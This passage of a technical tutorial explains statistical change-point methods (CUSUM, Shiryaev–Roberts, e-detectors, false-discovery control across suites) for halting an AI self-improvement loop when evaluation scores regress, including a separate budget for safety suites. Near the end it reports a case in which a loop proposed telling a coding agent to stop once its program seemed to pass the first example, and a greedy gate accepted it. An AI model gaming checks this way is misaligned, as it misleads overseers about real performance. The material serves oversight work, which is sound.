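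Both cumulative rules are slowest to detect a regression at the very start of monitoring, when the statistic is still at zero, so Pollak's and Lorden's criteria give the same worst-case delay for each rule. Shiryaev–Roberts is slightly faster on average than CUSUM when the regression comes long after monitoring began and the operators have restarted the rule after each false alarm. For a 2-point drop, its average delay is then 9.6 checkpoints, against 9.8 for CUSUM.

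A Shewhart chart is still useful for detecting sudden, large damage. In JMP's table, it is faster than a standard CUSUM once the drop exceeds 2.5 standard errors, or 5 points in the running example. But the gain is small, since at 6 points the Shewhart chart's delay is 2.0 checkpoints and the CUSUM's is 2.6.

### Why no rule can be much faster

Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM is optimal by his criterion as γ tends to infinity. Moustakides proved a stronger result in 1986: no rule with an ARL of at least γ has a smaller worst-case delay than the CUSUM calibrated to an ARL of exactly γ, provided the scores are independent and their distributions before and after the change are known.

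Lorden's argument used an older result about Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which adds up log-likelihood ratios until the total favours one of two hypotheses strongly enough. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) explain in *Beyond boundaries* that Wald's test needs the fewest observations on average, under either hypothesis, of all tests whose error probabilities are no larger. CUSUM amounts to running this test repeatedly, restarting each time the total returns to zero.

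How long the best rule takes depends on the average evidence per checkpoint after the regression. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

I = E₁[log(f₁(X)/f₀(X))],

where E₁ is the average over scores from the degraded system. For a normal distribution that shifts by θ standard errors, I = θ²/2. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, state the general lower bound, due to the statistician Tze Leung Lai. Any rule with an ARL of at least γ has a delay, by Pollak's criterion, of at least

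(log γ / I)(1 + o(1)),

where the o(1) term vanishes as γ grows.

To see why, suppose that a rule caught half of all 2-point drops within five checkpoints. By then the evidence has typically reached 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, so a healthy system produces scores like these about 1/e^2.5, or one-twelfth, as often as a degraded one. The rule would therefore raise a false alarm in about half of one-twelfth, or 4%, of healthy five-checkpoint periods, which is once every 120 checkpoints. For false alarms to be as rare as one in γ checkpoints, the evidence has to reach roughly log γ before the rule raises an alarm, and it accumulates by only I per checkpoint. Lai's proof makes this argument precise by converting probabilities under the degraded system into probabilities under the healthy one.

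A 2-point drop carries information of 0.5 per checkpoint, so the formula gives a delay of 6.9/0.5, or about 14 checkpoints. A 1-point drop carries 0.125 and takes about 55. The information is proportional to the square of the drop, so halving the drop quadruples the delay. These approximations are for large γ and are too high at γ = 1,000, where the calibrated delays are 10.3 and 30.6. The formula is more accurate for the added delay from a longer ARL. For a 2-point drop, it gives an increase of log 10/I, or 4.6 checkpoints, when the ARL is ten times longer, and in Moustakides and colleagues' exact figures the delay rises from 10.3 to 14.8. False alarms can therefore become much rarer with a modest increase in delay, provided that the drop is not too small.

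The logarithm is also why an absolute limit on false alarms lengthens the delay. If the operators allow a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, they have to divide that 5% among infinitely many possible starting dates, for instance by giving date j the share 1/(j(j + 1)). The evidence for a regression that starts on date j must then reach log 20 + log(j(j + 1)). For a 2-point drop, this takes about 24 checkpoints at date 100 and 34 at date 1,000. If the loop will run for only 200 checkpoints, the operators can instead set an ARL of 4,000. This gives about a 5% chance of a false alarm during the run and, by the same formula, a delay of about 17 checkpoints whenever the drop occurs.

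Operators can also shorten the delay by testing more items at each checkpoint, since the information per checkpoint is proportional to the number of items. With 800 items a day instead of 400, detection takes seven checkpoints instead of 14. The total number of items tested after the regression stays at about 5,500, so a few large checkpoints cost about as much as many small ones. Adding items does not help with day-to-day variation in the computing environment, which stays the same however many items are tested at each checkpoint.

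All these figures depend on using the correct standard error. For the clustered items in the earlier example, the standard error is 3.3 points instead of 2. This reduces the information in a 2-point drop from 0.5 to 0.18 per checkpoint and raises the estimated delay to 39 checkpoints. If the operators mistakenly keep using 2 points, the CUSUM with threshold 6.9 raises a false alarm about once every 110 checkpoints, instead of once in more than 6,000.

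An error in the assumed normal level can be even more damaging because CUSUM accumulates it. If the suite reuses fixed items that happen to be 1.4 points harder than the pool, and the operators still assume 80%, a healthy system would set off the alarm in about a month.

### When the size of the drop is unknown

Operators must choose a value of θ for the CUSUM recursion, but they rarely know how large a regression will be. A wrong guess adds delay but does not invalidate the false-alarm guarantee. JMP lists results for a CUSUM designed for a shift of one standard error, with a threshold of 5. In the running example, this rule takes about 10 checkpoints to detect a 2-point drop, 38 for a 1-point drop and 139 for a half-point drop. A rule designed for a 1-point drop would take about 31 checkpoints to detect a drop of that size, and only about 12 to detect a 2-point drop. Designing for the smallest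 drop that matters is therefore safer. Declines slower or smaller than that remain a problem for any tuned CUSUM.

The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) rule estimates the size of the drop from the data. For each possible starting checkpoint, the operators take the m scores since then and calculate their average shortfall z̄ in standard errors. If z̄ is positive, the evidence for a regression is mz̄²/2. The rule compares the largest value over all starting points with a threshold. In the invented example, the ten scores from day 7 onward average 77.6%, so z̄ is 1.2 and the evidence is 7.2, compared with 7.0 using the fixed guess of 2 points.

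Lorden showed that, for large γ, a GLR rule has the same delay of log γ/I as a CUSUM designed for the true drop, but the rule has drawbacks at realistic values of γ. Choosing the best-fitting drop after seeing the scores inflates the evidence, so the maximised likelihood ratio no longer averages 1 on a healthy system. The simple proof for the threshold log γ then fails, and operators have to set the threshold by simulation or use an approximation. The calculation also has no short recursion and needs all past scores. Lai proposed looking back over a limited window, but Shin and colleagues note that the best window length depends on the unknown drop.

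A mixture of Shiryaev–Roberts statistics keeps the simple guarantee. The operators could run three statistics, designed for drops of 1, 2 and 4 points, and sound the alarm when their average reaches γ. Each statistic has an expected value of t on a healthy system, so the average does too, and the earlier proof still applies.

The average reaches γ no later than any one of the three components reaches 3γ. Not knowing the size of the drop therefore requires at most about log 3 = 1.1 more units of evidence than using the best of the three, which means two extra checkpoints for a 2-point drop and nine for a 1-point drop. Ten components would add fewer than five checkpoints in the 2-point case. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the number of components needed depends on the threshold and on the gap between the healthy and degraded distributions. Shin and colleagues also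 let the number grow slowly over time, so that the rule can cover very small drops without a heavy calculation at the start.

### When the distribution of scores is unknown

Every rule so far uses the density of healthy scores, f₀. Partial credit, unreliable graders and pass rates near 100% can make the assumed density wrong. A newer approach assumes only that item scores lie between 0 and 1 and that a healthy system averages at least 80%.

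Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against the system on every item. If the item's score is x, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ(0.80 − x),

where λ sets the size of the bet and has to be chosen before the item is scored. With λ = 0.125, a failure multiplies the money by 1.1 and a pass multiplies it by 0.975. If the system passes exactly 80% of items, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.975 + 0.2 × 1.1 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the system passes more than 80%, the gambler loses money on average. A gambler who becomes rich is therefore evidence that the pass rate is below 80%.

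The gambler's money is an example of an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most one at any stopping time. By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that an e-process ever reaches 1/α under the null hypothesis is at most α. For α = 0.05, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20 units. If the probability of reaching 20 were above 5%, the expected money at that point would exceed one unit, which the definition rules out. The operators can therefore check the e-process after every item and still have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

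Betting item by item loses very little information. At a true pass rate of 78%, the logarithm of the money grows by 0.00122 per item on average, or 0.49 per checkpoint, compared with 0.5 under the normal approximation. If the operators had stored only each day's average score instead of item-level results, they would have had to bet much more cautiously. Knowing only that the average lies between 0 and 1, they could not set λ above 5 without risking negative money on a day with a perfect score. The growth rate would then be only 0.09 per checkpoint, and the first-order delay for γ = 1,000 would be 76 checkpoints instead of 14.

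Betting still requires fresh, independent draws. If ten items share a source, the result on one changes the odds on the next, so separate bets on them are no longer fair. The operators can restore fairness by betting once on each source's average. With the 40 sources of the earlier example, the delay is then about 39 checkpoints, the same as for a normal CUSUM with the correct standard error.

A single e-process also makes a poor monitor. During 100 healthy checkpoints the gambler loses almost everything, and after a 2-point drop it takes about 112 checkpoints to recover the losses and reach 1,000. Shin and colleagues solve this with an e-detector, a measure of evidence whose expected value, before any change, never exceeds the expected monitoring time. In the gambling picture, a new gambler arrives at each checkpoint with one fresh unit. The e-detector is the total money of all the gamblers.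 If Lₜ is the product of the day's multipliers, the total follows the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion:

M₀ = 0, Mₜ = Lₜ(Mₜ₋₁ + 1).

By checkpoint t the gamblers have brought in t units, and on a healthy system their expected total holdings are at most t. If the alarm sounds when M reaches γ, the ARL is at least γ, by the same argument as before. This guarantee holds even if the distribution of healthy scores changes between checkpoints. The system may improve, and its scores may become more or less variable, as long as the expected score never falls below 80%.

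Shin and colleagues also define a CUSUM version, which tracks the richest gambler's wealth instead of the total. They recommend the sum when the operators cannot calibrate a lower threshold, because it never raises an alarm later than the CUSUM version at the same threshold. Using an uncalibrated threshold adds only a modest delay. For a 2-point drop with normally distributed scores, a Shiryaev–Roberts threshold of 1,000 gives a delay of about 12 checkpoints, compared with 11 for the calibrated one. *E-detectors* proves that the worst-case average delay is at most 19 checkpoints.

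The operators still have to choose λ, which corresponds to guessing the size of the drop. They can average several e-detectors with different bets, with the same logarithmic penalty as before, or adjust λ using earlier results. But they must not pick the most successful bet afterwards. Shin and colleagues warn that taking the maximum over bets generally destroys the guarantee, which is another form of the problem with the GLR.

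Their worked example comes from basketball. They monitored the Cleveland Cavaliers' margin of victory or defeat in each game from 2010 to 2018, looking for a rise in the average from −1 or less to above +1. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points, and set the threshold for an ARL of at least 1,000 games. The alarm sounded during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team. A conventional CUSUM would have needed a model of the margins, whose average and spread varied from season to season.

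### E-valuator and black-box scores

Some monitors track a verifier's scores instead of a pass rate. A verifier is a model that scores each step an agent takes, and its scores may not reliably reflect the probability of success. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) turns such scores into a sequential test. The null hypothesis is that the agent's run will end in a correct answer, and an alarm stops the run early.

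The method starts from a set of finished runs that people or an automatic check have marked as correct or incorrect. For each step, a simple classifier learns to predict failure from all the scores so far. Bayes' rule then converts its prediction into an estimate of

Mₜ = p(scores up to step t | failure) / p(scores up to step t | success).

The exact ratio would be the e-process with the fastest expected logarithmic growth on failing runs. Ville's inequality would allow a threshold of 1/α with no further work.

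An estimated ratio has no such guarantee, because classifier errors can raise its average above 1 on successful runs. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore set the threshold using successful runs that were not used to train the classifier. They record the highest value of Mₜ in each run and choose a threshold high enough that few successful runs would cross it. A binomial calculation accounts for the limited number of runs, so that with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of these runs, the false-alarm rate is at most α. If α and δ are both 5%, this requires at least 59 successful runs. With fewer, the method sets an infinite threshold and never raises an alarm.

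Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six datasets with three agents. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, they allowed a false-alarm rate of 40%. Stopping whenever the raw verifier score fell below 0.4 caught 84% of failing runs but also stopped 60% of successful ones. E-valuator caught 78% of failing runs and stopped 31% of successful ones. Calibrating a threshold for the raw scores in the same way stopped only 12% of successful runs but caught only 36% of failing ones, so most of the benefit came from the likelihood ratio. On MATH, a set of competition problems, E-valuator with α = 30% stopped failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, while the alternatives took at least 6.8.

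A false-alarm rate of 30% or 40% may be acceptable when an alarm ends one run that uses little compute, but it would be far too high for a trigger that halts a whole loop. E-valuator also solves an easier problem, because each run counts as a success or a failure from the beginning and the test does not have to look for an unknown starting point. It limits the false-alarm probability per run instead of the ARL.

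The need for calibration runs is a greater obstacle. An agent may complete hundreds of comparable runs in a day, but an improvement loop has only one history. Its operators could test one frozen version repeatedly on fresh items and use those healthy sequences to set the threshold. They would also need examples of degraded versions to train the classifier, and a regression unlike those examples might produce little evidence. The threshold would still control the false-alarm rate, but the detection delay would be unknown.

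## Watching many tasks at once

An improvement loop can damage one ability and leave the rest intact, so its operators have to monitor all 50 suites. If each suite has its own chart with an ARL of 1,000 and the suites are independent, 50 healthy suites will together raise a false alarm about every 20 checkpoints. A trigger that halts the loop at the first alarm would then stop it needlessly every three weeks.

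How to fix this depends on what the operators want to know. They only need to know whether anything has got worse to halt the loop, but to repair the damage they also need to know which suites have regressed, and that takes more evidence. If 20 suites all look slightly weak, the operators can be confident that something is wrong without being confident about any particular suite.

### Counting false reports

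Suppose a rule reports R suites as regressed, and V of them are in fact healthy. Statisticians use three measures of error:

- The familywise error rate (FWER) is the probability that V is at least 1.
- The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of V/R, where an empty report counts as zero.
- The expected number of false reports is the average of V.

The FDR is never larger than the FWER, which is never larger than the expected number of false reports.

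With 50 healthy suites, the rule that flags every suite below 76% has a 68% chance of a false alarm, which is its FWER. The FDR is also 68%, because when nothing has regressed, every flag is false. Now suppose ten of the suites have really fallen to 74%. On average, the rule flags about eight of them, along with 0.9 healthy suites. The FWER is still 60%, but the FDR is only about 9%. Engineers who investigate each flagged suite may accept this, since most of their investigations will find a real problem.

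The standard methods for controlling these errors start from p-values. A suite's p-value is the probability that a healthy suite would score this low or lower. With K suites and an error limit of α, the Bonferroni rule reports every suite whose p-value is at most α/K. The expected number of false reports is then at most K × α/K = α, and the FWER is also at most α. Both limits hold however the suites are correlated.

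The Benjamini–Hochberg rule is more lenient when several suites look bad. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most rα/K, and reports the first r suites. At most about rα healthy suites would fall below that limit by chance, so the share of false alarms among the r reported suites is about α or less. The table applies both rules to invented scores from ten suites at one checkpoint, with α = 5%.

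| Suite | Score (%) | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long documents | 74.25 | 0.0020 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Database queries | 75.25 | 0.0088 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| Translation | 75.5 | 0.0122 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| Unit tests | 76.0 | 0.0228 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Arithmetic | 77.5 | 0.1056 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| Five others | 78.5 or more | above 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.030 to 0.050 |

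Only the long-document suite counts as regressed under Bonferroni. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, database queries and translation do too, and with no correction, so would the unit-test suite. The choice of rule can also change the conclusions of real benchmark studies. *ProactBench* (2026) tested 36 correlations between benchmark scores across 16 models. Six linked one of its new scores to existing benchmarks. Three of these were significant under Benjamini–Hochberg, but none were under Holm's method, a refinement of Bonferroni that also controls the FWER.

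Benjamini–Hochberg's guarantee depends on how the suites are related. *Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses Controlling False Discovery and Nondiscovery Rates* (Bartroff and Song, 2013) extends the rule to data that arrive over time, as in a clinical trial with many outcomes. This version controls the FDR when the streams are independent. Under arbitrary dependence, the bound grows by a logarithmic factor, which is about 4.5 for 50 suites. The method also lets researchers stop collecting data on an outcome once they have decided about it. Loop operators can't do this, because a healthy suite may regress later.

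### Why the FDR is 100% at a false first alarm

A trigger checks the suites repeatedly and stops at a time that depends on the data. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* that stopping this way makes the usual error rates unusable for any rule with a finite average run length (ARL).

If no suite ever regresses, a rule with a finite ARL will still eventually raise an alarm, and every suite it flags will be healthy. A pause trigger halts the loop at the first alarm, so in this case its FDR and FWER are both exactly 1. Raising the ARL from 1,000 to 10,000 delays the false alarm but leaves both rates at 1.

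Controlling the FDR separately at each checkpoint doesn't control it for a user who stops at the first report. Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated a method by the statisticians Axel Gandy and Din-Houn Lau, which applies Benjamini–Hochberg to CUSUM statistics at every checkpoint. With 100 healthy streams and a limit of 5%, the FDR was 5.1% at checkpoint 100, 5.4% at checkpoint 200 and 4.7% at checkpoint 400. But when the simulated user stopped at the first report within 400 checkpoints, the FDR was 91%, because the small chance of a false report at each checkpoint accumulated.

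The proof concerns the worst case, in which nothing ever regresses. If regressions are common, many first alarms will be correct. Bayesian methods rely on this by assuming a probability of change at each checkpoint, but the operators of a new loop have little basis for choosing that probability. In the simulations, one Bayesian method had an FDR of 3.8% at the first report when changes occurred at the assumed rate, but 95% when nothing changed.

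### Error over patience

Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose a measure that allows more error in longer runs. Error over patience (EOP) is an error rate divided by the expected monitoring time:

EOP = sup (error rate at τ) / E[τ],

where τ is the stopping time and the supremum covers all such times with a finite expectation and all possible dates of change in every suite. The error rate can be the FDR, the FWER or the expected number of false reports.

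If the EOP is at most α, then the error rate is at most αB for any stopping rule that runs for at most B checkpoints on average. An α of 0.001 guarantees an ARL of at least 1,000. It also limits the FDR to 5% if the operators expect to stop within 50 checkpoints, and to 20% if they expect to stop within 200. For a run of 1,000 checkpoints the limit is 100%, which rules nothing out. Operators who want an FDR of 5% over 400 checkpoints need an α of 0.05/400 = 0.000125, which implies an ARL of at least 8,000.

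Two procedures meet such a limit. Both use an e-detector M for each suite, such as the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic from the single-suite case.

- The e-d-Bonferroni procedure reports every suite for which M is at least K/α.
- The e-d-BH procedure sorts the e-detectors from largest to smallest, finds the largest r for which the r-th is at least K/(αr), and reports the first r suites.

The FDR of e-d-BH is at most αE[τ], where τ is the stopping time. If e-d-BH reports N suites, each has an M of at least K/(αN). A healthy suite in the report adds 1/N to the false share, and 1/N is at most αM/K. The total false share is therefore at most α/K times the sum of M over the healthy suites. Before a regression, the expected value of M at τ is at most E[τ]. There are at most K healthy suites, which gives the bound. By a similar argument, the expected number of false reports under e-d-Bonferroni is at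 most αE[τ], which also bounds the FWER.

This argument works only if the bound on M holds at any stopping time, including one that depends on the other suites. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) shows that this property is stronger than controlling the ARL. Operators who use simulation to lower the thresholds until the ARL is exactly 1,000 therefore lose the EOP guarantee.

The guarantee also covers loops in which some suites have already regressed, while the ARL applies only when none has. If the operators halt the loop only when the rule reports five suites at once, and at most two have really regressed, at least three of the reports are false. With an α of 0.001, the expected time until such a halt is at least 600 checkpoints under e-d-BH and 3,000 under e-d-Bonferroni.

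The underlying method, e-BH, has already been useful in tests of AI models. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, studied automated systems that search for patterns in a model's behaviour, such as a tendency to write long summaries. Without correction, 40% to 95% of the reported patterns were false. Adding e-BH reduced the FDR to around its 10% target, but the systems found 36% fewer true patterns on average for the same number of queries. The corrected systems spent half of their queries testing patterns instead of looking for them. Madras and colleagues also note that e-BH normally requires users to fix the maximum number of hypotheses in advance. Operators who plan to add suites later should therefore set K to the final number. The drawback is small, since doubling K adds only log 2 = 0.7 to the log threshold.

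### Bounding the ordinary error instead

Operators can limit the ordinary FDR if they give up the finite ARL and replace each e-detector with an e-process, whose expected value stays at or below one however long monitoring lasts. Dandapanthula and Ramdas show that the same reporting rule then keeps the FDR at or below α at every stopping time. If nothing ever regresses, the probability of ever reporting anything is also at most α.

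The disadvantage is that late regressions take longer to detect, as they do with an absolute limit on false alarms for a single suite. With 50 suites, an α of 5% and the same shares for the possible starting dates as in the single-suite example, a 2-point drop in one suite takes about 23 checkpoints to detect if it happens at checkpoint 10, 32 at checkpoint 100 and 41 at checkpoint 1,000. Halme and Koivunen describe the same drawback in older methods that bound the worst-case FDR with thresholds that rise over time.

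For a run of 200 checkpoints, e-detectors with an α of 0.05/200 keep the FDR at or below 5% no matter when the operators stop, and they detect a drop about 24 checkpoints after it occurs, whether it comes early or late in the run. E-processes are more useful when a loop has no planned end and a false halt would be so disruptive that the operators want a good chance of never having one.

### How the procedures performed in simulations

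Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested their procedures on 100 independent streams over 400 checkpoints, with an error budget of 5%. The affected streams shifted by half a standard error, equivalent to a 1-point drop in the running example. The thresholds were 800,000/r for e-d-BH and 800,000 for e-d-Bonferroni.

The table shows how long each rule took to have 80% of the affected streams flagged at the same time. The separate charts use a threshold of 8,000, which accounts for the length of the run but not for the number of streams. SHEREF, from *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (2025), divides each Shiryaev–Roberts statistic by the number of checkpoints so far and then applies e-BH. This controls the FDR at each fixed checkpoint but not at the first report.

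| Rule | Chance of any report in 400 healthy checkpoints | Checkpoints to find 80% of 10 regressions | Checkpoints to find 80% of 50 regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-d-BH | 3.1% | 85 | 77 |
| e-d-Bonferroni | 3.1% | 104 | 112 |
| Separate charts | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| SHEREF | 5.9% | 77 | 68 |

The separate charts were the fastest, but they are useless as a pause trigger because they almost always raised a false alarm. The e-d-BH procedure found the affected streams faster than e-d-Bonferroni, especially when 50 streams had changed, because each flagged stream lowers the threshold for the others. However, e-d-Bonferroni raised its first alarm nearly as soon. When 50 streams changed at checkpoint 101, e-d-BH made its first report after 29 checkpoints on average and e-d-Bonferroni after 30.

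On average, that first report correctly listed only two of the 50 affected streams. Operators should therefore not assume that an alarm lists every damaged suite. They can run more tests on the halted version to find the rest.

### Fifty suites in the running example

For an overall ARL of 1,000 with 50 suites, each suite's threshold has to rise from 1,000 to 50,000, which raises the log threshold from 6.9 to 10.8. A 2-point drop in one suite provides 0.5 units of evidence per checkpoint, so the detection delay grows from about 14 checkpoints to 22. For a 1-point drop, it grows from about 55 to 87. Calibrated CUSUM thresholds would reduce the delay for a 2-point drop to about 18 checkpoints.

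This added delay is modest for watching 50 abilities instead of one. Additional suites add even less, because the threshold depends on the logarithm of their number. With 500 suites, the delay for a 2-point drop would be 26 checkpoints. The e-d-BH procedure can shorten the delay when several suites regress together. If ten suites fall by 2 points, the rule reports all ten once each e-detector reaches only 5,000, which takes about 17 checkpoints.

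Separate charts are much worse at detecting a small decline across all suites. If all 50 fall by 0.4 points, a fifth of a standard error, each suite provides 0.02 units of evidence per checkpoint. A typical chart would need about 540 checkpoints (10.8/0.02) to cross its threshold. The first of the 50 would cross sooner by luck, after perhaps 150 to 200 checkpoints.

Pooling the evidence, which here means running a CUSUM on the average score of all 50 suites, makes this decline easy to detect. The average has a standard error of 2/√50 = 0.28 points, so a fall of 0.4 points is 1.4 standard errors. When the suites are independent, their log-likelihood ratios add up, so together they provide 1 unit of evidence per checkpoint. A single pooled chart needs a log threshold of only 6.9, so it detects the decline after about 7 checkpoints.

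However, narrow damage barely changes the average score. A 2-point drop in one suite lowers it by only 0.04 points. Even a pooled chart designed for a change that small would take about 690 checkpoints to detect it, and a chart designed for a 0.4-point fall might never detect it, because its running total would keep falling back to zero.

### Combining evidence across suites

Since nobody knows in advance how many suites a bad change will affect, statisticians have looked for rules that work for both narrow and broad regressions. The simplest rules use the maximum or the sum of the suites' CUSUM statistics. *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams* (Liu, Zhang and Mei, 2016) explains that the maximum works well when very few streams change, while the sum, which Yajun Mei proposed in 2010, works well when many do. The sum also doesn't require all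 the streams to change at the same time. This could help in an improvement loop, where a flaw in a shared tool may affect some tasks immediately and others only after further changes.

The sum is slow to detect narrow changes because it includes noise from every healthy suite. A CUSUM is never negative, so this noise adds up instead of canceling out, and the threshold has to be high enough to allow for it.

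Xie and Siegmund (2012), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, proposed a mixture statistic that filters out most of this noise. It assumes that a share p₀ of the streams has changed. For each possible starting checkpoint, it takes the evidence ℓₖ that has built up in stream k since then and computes

Σₖ log(1 − p₀ + p₀ exp(ℓₖ)).

The alarm sounds when the largest of these sums over all starting checkpoints crosses a threshold. A stream adds almost nothing to a sum when its evidence is weak, and about ℓₖ − log(1/p₀) when its evidence is strong. With p₀ at 10%, each stream needs about 2.3 units of evidence before it adds much to the sum.

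Xie and Siegmund compared the rules on 100 streams, with an ARL of about 5,000 and a shift of one standard error, which is a 2-point drop in the running example. The table gives the average delays, measured in checkpoints.

| Streams affected, out of 100 | Maximum | Sum of CUSUMs | Mixture, p₀ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 53.2 | 31.6 |
| 3 | 18.1 | 23.0 | 14.2 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 9.6 | 6.7 |
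| 50 | 8.6 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The mixture detects changes fastest whenever three or more streams change, and it takes only six checkpoints longer than the maximum when just one does. The sum is never the fastest in this comparison. The mixture is also fairly robust to a wrong guess about p₀. For greater safety, Xie and Siegmund suggest running two mixtures in parallel, one for narrow changes and one for broad ones, and raising an alarm when either crosses its threshold. When 2 of 400 streams changed, this reduced the delay from 27 checkpoints to 23.

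Dandapanthula and Ramdas made a similar comparison with 50 streams and an ARL of 1,000, as in the running example. When 25 streams shifted by the equivalent of 0.8 points, the largest CUSUM took 27 checkpoints to raise an alarm, the mixture 9 and the sum 8. When only five streams shifted, the largest CUSUM took 44, the mixture 34 and the sum 37. But the mixture raised a false alarm before checkpoint 101 in about 9% of runs, compared with 4% for the largest CUSUM, although the two rules had similar ARLs.

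The thresholds for the sum and the mixture come from simulations or approximations. With e-detectors, the operators can combine broad and narrow monitoring without calibration. They run one e-detector on the pooled evidence and one on each of the 50 suites. They give half the weight to the pooled e-detector, divide the other half equally among the suites, and halt the loop when the weighted average reaches 1,000. Because a weighted average of e-detectors is also an e-detector, the ARL is at least 1,000. Halving the weight adds log 2 to each log threshold, so the 0.4-point fall in all suites takes about 8 checkpoints to detect instead of 7, and the 2-point drop in one suite takes about 23 instead of 22.

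The pooled e-detector has to multiply the suites' likelihood ratios, because averaging the 50 separate e-detectors is much less effective. Dandapanthula and Ramdas show that the average gives a valid alarm that never comes later than e-d-Bonferroni's. But even if all 50 suites declined in step, each would still have to reach a log evidence of 6.9 on its own, which takes about 345 checkpoints for a 0.4-point fall.

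### When suites move together

Across AI models, scores on different tasks are strongly correlated. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explains 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 language models on ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study in which the average correlation between two tasks was 0.56. These figures suggest that weakening a model's general ability would lower its scores on many suites at once, which is a reason to include a pooled chart. But the figures come from comparing different models, often of very different sizes. A loop makes small changes to one system, and a harmful change may lower scores on far fewer suites.

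Operators also can't tell from the figures whether the noise in the suites is correlated, which determines the false-alarm rate. When each suite draws fresh items, the most likely source of shared noise is the computing environment.

Separate charts work well even when noise is correlated. The Bonferroni bound holds under any dependence, and when healthy suites tend to cross their thresholds together, the first false alarm usually comes later. The e-d-BH guarantee doesn't require independence either, only that each suite's e-detector remain valid given the past scores of all the suites. When Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated streams with a correlation of 0.5, the FDR stayed well below 5%. The condition fails if a disturbance lasts several days. Low scores across all suites on Monday would then predict low scores on Tuesday, even for a healthy suite, and bets against that suite would no longer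 be fair.

Pooled charts are far more sensitive to noise that the suites share. Suppose the environment shifts the scores of all 50 suites together, with a standard deviation of 1 point from day to day. The standard error of the average score then rises from 0.28 points to 1.04. With the correct standard error, the pooled chart needs about 93 checkpoints, instead of 7, to detect a fall of 0.4 points. If the operators keep using 0.28, the chart raises a false alarm about every nine checkpoints.

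Liu and colleagues suggest modelling the normal behaviour of the streams and monitoring only deviations from that model. In an improvement loop, this could hide a real problem, because subtracting each day's average from every suite's score removes not only the shared noise but also any regression that affects all suites equally. Operators cannot tell a server problem from a general decline in the system using the suite scores alone. They can if they also test a frozen version on the same day in the same environment, since a server problem lowers both versions' scores while a regression lowers only the new one's.

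### A separate error budget for safety suites

So far every suite has had an equal share of the false-alarm budget. But a fall in the refusal rate for harmful requests is usually more serious than a fall in translation quality. With equal shares, each minor suite the operators add also delays detection of a safety regression.

Unequal shares solve this problem with little added delay for the other suites. In Halme and Koivunen's formulation, each possible set of affected streams gets a weight p, the weights add up to 1, and the set's log threshold rises by log(1/p). Suppose five of the 50 suites test safety and the operators give them half of the budget. Each safety suite then has a weight of 0.1 and a log threshold of 9.2, while each of the other 45 has a log threshold of 11.4. A 2-point drop takes 18 checkpoints to detect in a safety suite and 23 in another suite, compared with 22 under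 equal shares. If the operators later add 450 minor suites, the safety delay remains 18 checkpoints, whereas equal shares would raise it to 26.

The budget has to cover both groups. If the operators allowed each group its own ARL of 1,000, the loop would halt falsely about once every 500 checkpoints. The FDR does not add up across groups in this way because it is a proportion. *Simultaneous inference* (2008) shows, for a Bayesian version of the FDR, that keeping the rate at a given level in each of two groups also keeps it at that level in the two combined.

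The reverse is not true, so a single FDR limit for all suites is risky. If a rule correctly reports 19 minor regressions and falsely reports one safety regression, only 5% of its reports are false, but its only safety report is wrong. Under e-d-BH, the 19 minor reports also make such an error more likely, because they lower the threshold for a twentieth suite from 50,000 to 2,500, and that suite could be a safety suite with little evidence against it. Operators can avoid this by running e-d-BH on the minor suites alone, where a false report takes some of an engineer's time, and using e-d-Bonferroni with a separate budget for the safety suites.

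## Testing each proposed change before it is kept

The acceptance gate, the rule that decides whether a candidate replaces the incumbent, affects how many real regressions a pause trigger has to find. Most improvement loops use a greedy gate, which keeps any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent on a small set of items. Several researchers have recently proposed statistical gates that require stronger evidence, but they disagree about which error to limit. A gate can limit the chance that any given useless candidate passes, the chance that at least one does during the whole run, or the share of accepted changes that do harm.

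### What a greedy gate lets through

Suppose a greedy gate keeps any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent. If it runs both on the same 40 items and they disagree on 10% of them, a candidate with no effect will pass about 40% of the time, and one that is really 2 points worse will pass about 25% of the time. With 400 items, the worse candidate passes only 9% of the time, but the one with no effect passes 47% of the time because ties are rarer.

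Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) describe one such mistake in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*. Their loop edited the instructions of a programming agent, and in round 17 it proposed telling the agent to stop once its program seemed to pass the first example in the problem. On 40 validation problems, four scores rose, two fell and 34 stayed the same. The average rose from 60.5% to 64.5%, so the greedy gate accepted the change. But on 300 held-out problems, the average fell from 75.1% to 67.0%.

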